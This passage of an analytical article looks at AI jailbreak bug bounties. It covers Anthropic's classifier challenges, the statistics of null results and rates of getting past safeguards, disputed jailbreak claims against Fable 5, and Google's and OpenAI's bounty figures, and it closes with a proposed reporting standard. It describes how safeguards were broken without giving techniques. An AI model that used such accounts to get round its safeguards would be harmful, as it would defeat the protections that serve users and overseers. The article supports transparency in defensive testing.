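| Hours without a universal jailbreak | Highest rate the result leaves plausible |
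|---|---|
| 1,000 | One per 330 hours |
| 1,736 (Anthropic's newest system) | One per 580 hours |
| 3,000 (private test, cautious figure) | One per 1,000 hours |
| 4,720 (private test, central estimate) | One per 1,600 hours |

At a rate of one success per 1,000 hours, five people working full-time for five weeks, or 1,000 hours in total, would have a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The private test doesn't show that the rate was that high, but it can't rule it out. A developer worried about a well-funded group needs a much longer test than one worried about a lone amateur.

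The calculation also assumes a steady rate, and the rate in the public challenge clearly wasn't steady. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,600 by the end of the fifth day, when no one had yet cleared all eight levels. If the challenge had ended then, Anthropic would have had another null result, and an analyst would have concluded that people clear the challenge at most once per 880 hours. In the remaining 1,100 hours or so, four entrants cleared it, which is about once per 260 hours. People learn as they go, and Anthropic's announcement of cash prizes on the third day may have drawn in more effort toward the end.

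How the hours are divided among participants also matters. By the central estimate, participants in the private test averaged 26 hours each, which is about as long as the average finder needed to break the first system in the later tests, but far less than the 100 hours someone needed to break the second. A hundred people who each give up after 20 hours produce 2,000 hours of testing, but they may never find a jailbreak that takes one person 100 hours.

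A null result is less reassuring when measured in people instead of hours. Suppose some people can beat a system and others can't, however long they try. If none of 183 testers succeeds, by the same rule of thumb up to 3/183 of similar people, or about one in 60, could be able to beat it. A group of a few hundred such people could therefore include several capable attackers.

All of this assumes that the testers resemble real attackers. Testers have some advantages, since they get feedback on their answers and Anthropic has no reason to ban them for trying. But real attackers could be more skilled, better funded or more patient. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no bounty participant got the third system to answer every question in roughly the detail of an unguarded model. But a footnote adds that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for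 it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Null results are still useful, but they don't prove that no jailbreak exists. The third system's remaining jailbreaks seem to require much more skill than the techniques that beat the public challenge, and fewer people have that skill. The results for the newest system show only that bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that they found one attack that got answers to most of the questions after 30 hours.

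### What testing found on Fable 5

Before it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organizations had tested it and its sister model for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). An hour of testing by a government specialist is probably more useful than an hour by an average bounty entrant. Within days, though, the government ordered restrictions that took both models offline because of a finding that Anthropic considered narrow.

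Both the null result and the finding could be accurate, since a search for universal jailbreaks provides little evidence about narrow ones. Officials appear to have cared about what one successful request could reveal, while Anthropic had mainly reported on whether a single technique could work on every prohibited request.

0DIN claims that eleven jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 before the model went offline, and it expects the count to rise. 0DIN tests new models against the techniques it has collected, so it has an interest in showing that its collection matters. It also counts techniques that work on only one topic, so all eleven could be real without contradicting Anthropic.

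Pliny the Liberator's claim to have bypassed the same safeguards held up less well. According to Kovacs, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of his examples and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had gotten genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards. Outsiders can't check that review because only Anthropic can see the logs.

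### Google's and OpenAI's totals

In the first year after Google extended its rewards to generative AI products, it received over 140 reports about them and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which Google says is similar to the rate across its other programs. This is a little surprising, because its staff found AI flaws hard to reproduce. The similar rate suggests that AI reports weren't much worse than ordinary ones, at least before language models made it easy to write bad reports.

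One in six is about 23 reports that led to changes. For comparison, Google's web program received 43 valid reports in its first week in 2010. The AI program excluded jailbreaks, and AI features were a much smaller target in 2023 than Google's websites had been in 2010. The other AI reports presumably included duplicates, out-of-scope jailbreaks and mistakes, but Google didn't publish a breakdown.

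The amounts rose quickly after that. In April 2025 Google invited researchers to Tokyo for a live event devoted to AI flaws, where they filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. That's eight times what the AI program had paid in its whole first year, for about half as many reports. Google held three other events that year:

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
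| Tokyo (AI) | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale (cloud services) | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City (AI, Android, cloud and other targets) | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

Reports from the Tokyo event earned about as much as reports from the general events, so Google doesn't seem to value AI flaws less than other flaws. The first-year average was lower, at about $360 per report, probably in large part because the people Google invited to Tokyo were ones it expected to find something. The Tokyo event accounted for only about 2% of Google's bounty spending in 2025, which went to more than 700 researchers across all its programs.

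OpenAI had rewarded 409 flaws through its security bounty by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is between 11 and 12 a month since April 2023. The count doesn't show how severe the flaws were or how much OpenAI paid for them, and neither do the advertised maximum rewards. Clubic points out that OpenAI's example of a $171,925 reward is an illustration, not an actual payment.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about its biology bounties. When it made the program ongoing in July 2026, it announced a higher reward but did not report any results from the three earlier rounds, including how many people had applied or submitted entries and whether anyone had won. The higher reward could equally mean that nobody had succeeded, that somebody had and OpenAI wanted more, or that too few skilled people were applying. The participants know more, but their non-disclosure agreements prevent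 them from discussing it.

### What programs leave out

| | Anthropic's private test | Anthropic's public challenge | Anthropic's four later systems | Google's first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Applicants, invitees and active testers | Yes | No | No |
| Hours | Yes, with a margin of error | Yes | Only for the newest system | No |
| Partial successes | Yes | Yes, by level | Only attacks that answered more than five questions | Not applicable |
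| Unsuccessful or excluded reports | Yes | Mostly automated grading | No | Only the share that led to a change |
| Total paid | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time to fix | Not applicable to a prototype | Not applicable, since Anthropic froze the system | No | No |

The published account of the private test is the closest to complete, probably because it appeared in a research paper, whose readers would expect a full report. The later paper covers more systems but includes less information about the people who attacked them.

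To judge how a program treats participants, a prospective tester needs to know how many reports it rejected and why. If two programs each announce five valid findings, but one received 10 reports and the other received 1,000, the second may be getting mostly machine-written junk, or it may be rejecting good work.

Almost no programs report how long they take to fix flaws, although fixing flaws is the main reason to run a bounty. Users are much better off if a program finds ten jailbreaks and blocks each within a day than if it finds two and leaves them open for six months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also asked for time-to-fix figures.

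Anthropic has begun to include bounties in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The prompt injection chapter of one 2026 card has a section called "Live bug bounty across surfaces". System cards are a good place for such evidence because customers and officials already read them and outsiders have started to grade them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, rather than how safe the models are. Such reviews would be more useful if every card reported bounty results in the same form.

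### A minimum report

A jailbreak bounty should publish at least the following:

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model and safeguards tested, the dates, and the share of harmless requests refused | A system that refuses 44% of its traffic is easy to defend |
| Numbers of applicants, accepted testers and active testers, with a definition of "active" | The averages depend on who counts |
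| Total hours, how the developer estimated them, and the longest effort by one person | Many short attempts can miss what one long attempt would find |
| The number of questions, the pass mark and the retries allowed | "No universal jailbreak" has meant both half detail and full detail |
| Reports received, reports rejected with reasons, and how many questions each valid report answered | Readers can see near misses |
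| Universal jailbreaks that anyone else found in the same system | Experts may succeed where the bounty's testers failed |
| Total paid and the number of people paid | Future testers can judge whether to enter |
| Median and longest time from report to fix, and whether the fix survived a retest | Users benefit only when the developer repairs the flaw |

Hours and universality would make little sense as measures for a bounty on hijacked agents. Such a program could instead report how often each accepted attack worked and how many times staff tried an attack before rejecting the report. A null result would be even harder to interpret for agents than for jailbreaks, because participants look for many kinds of harm in many products, with no fixed list of questions.

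An attacker learns much less from these numbers than from a description of the technique, and Anthropic has already published that somebody broke a system in 30 hours. A developer that still worries the numbers might encourage attackers could wait to publish them until it has replaced the safeguards it tested. It shouldn't wait much longer than that, because the results could become outdated. Those from the Sonnet 3.7 bounty appeared in January 2026, after Anthropic had moved on to other models.

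Publishing results makes honest companies look bad, because a developer that reports 13 serious jailbreaks seems less safe than one that reports none, even if the second has 50. Publication therefore works best if several developers agree to do it together, and if customers and officials learn to ask why a company has released no figures.

Someone outside the company should also confirm the numbers. Bounty platforms are well suited to this because they already have records of reports, decisions and payments. HackerOne, for instance, could confirm how many reports Anthropic received and how many it paid for without revealing any of the prompts. HackerOne depends on Anthropic's business, so it isn't fully independent, but confirming false numbers would risk its reputation with every tester who knew they were wrong.
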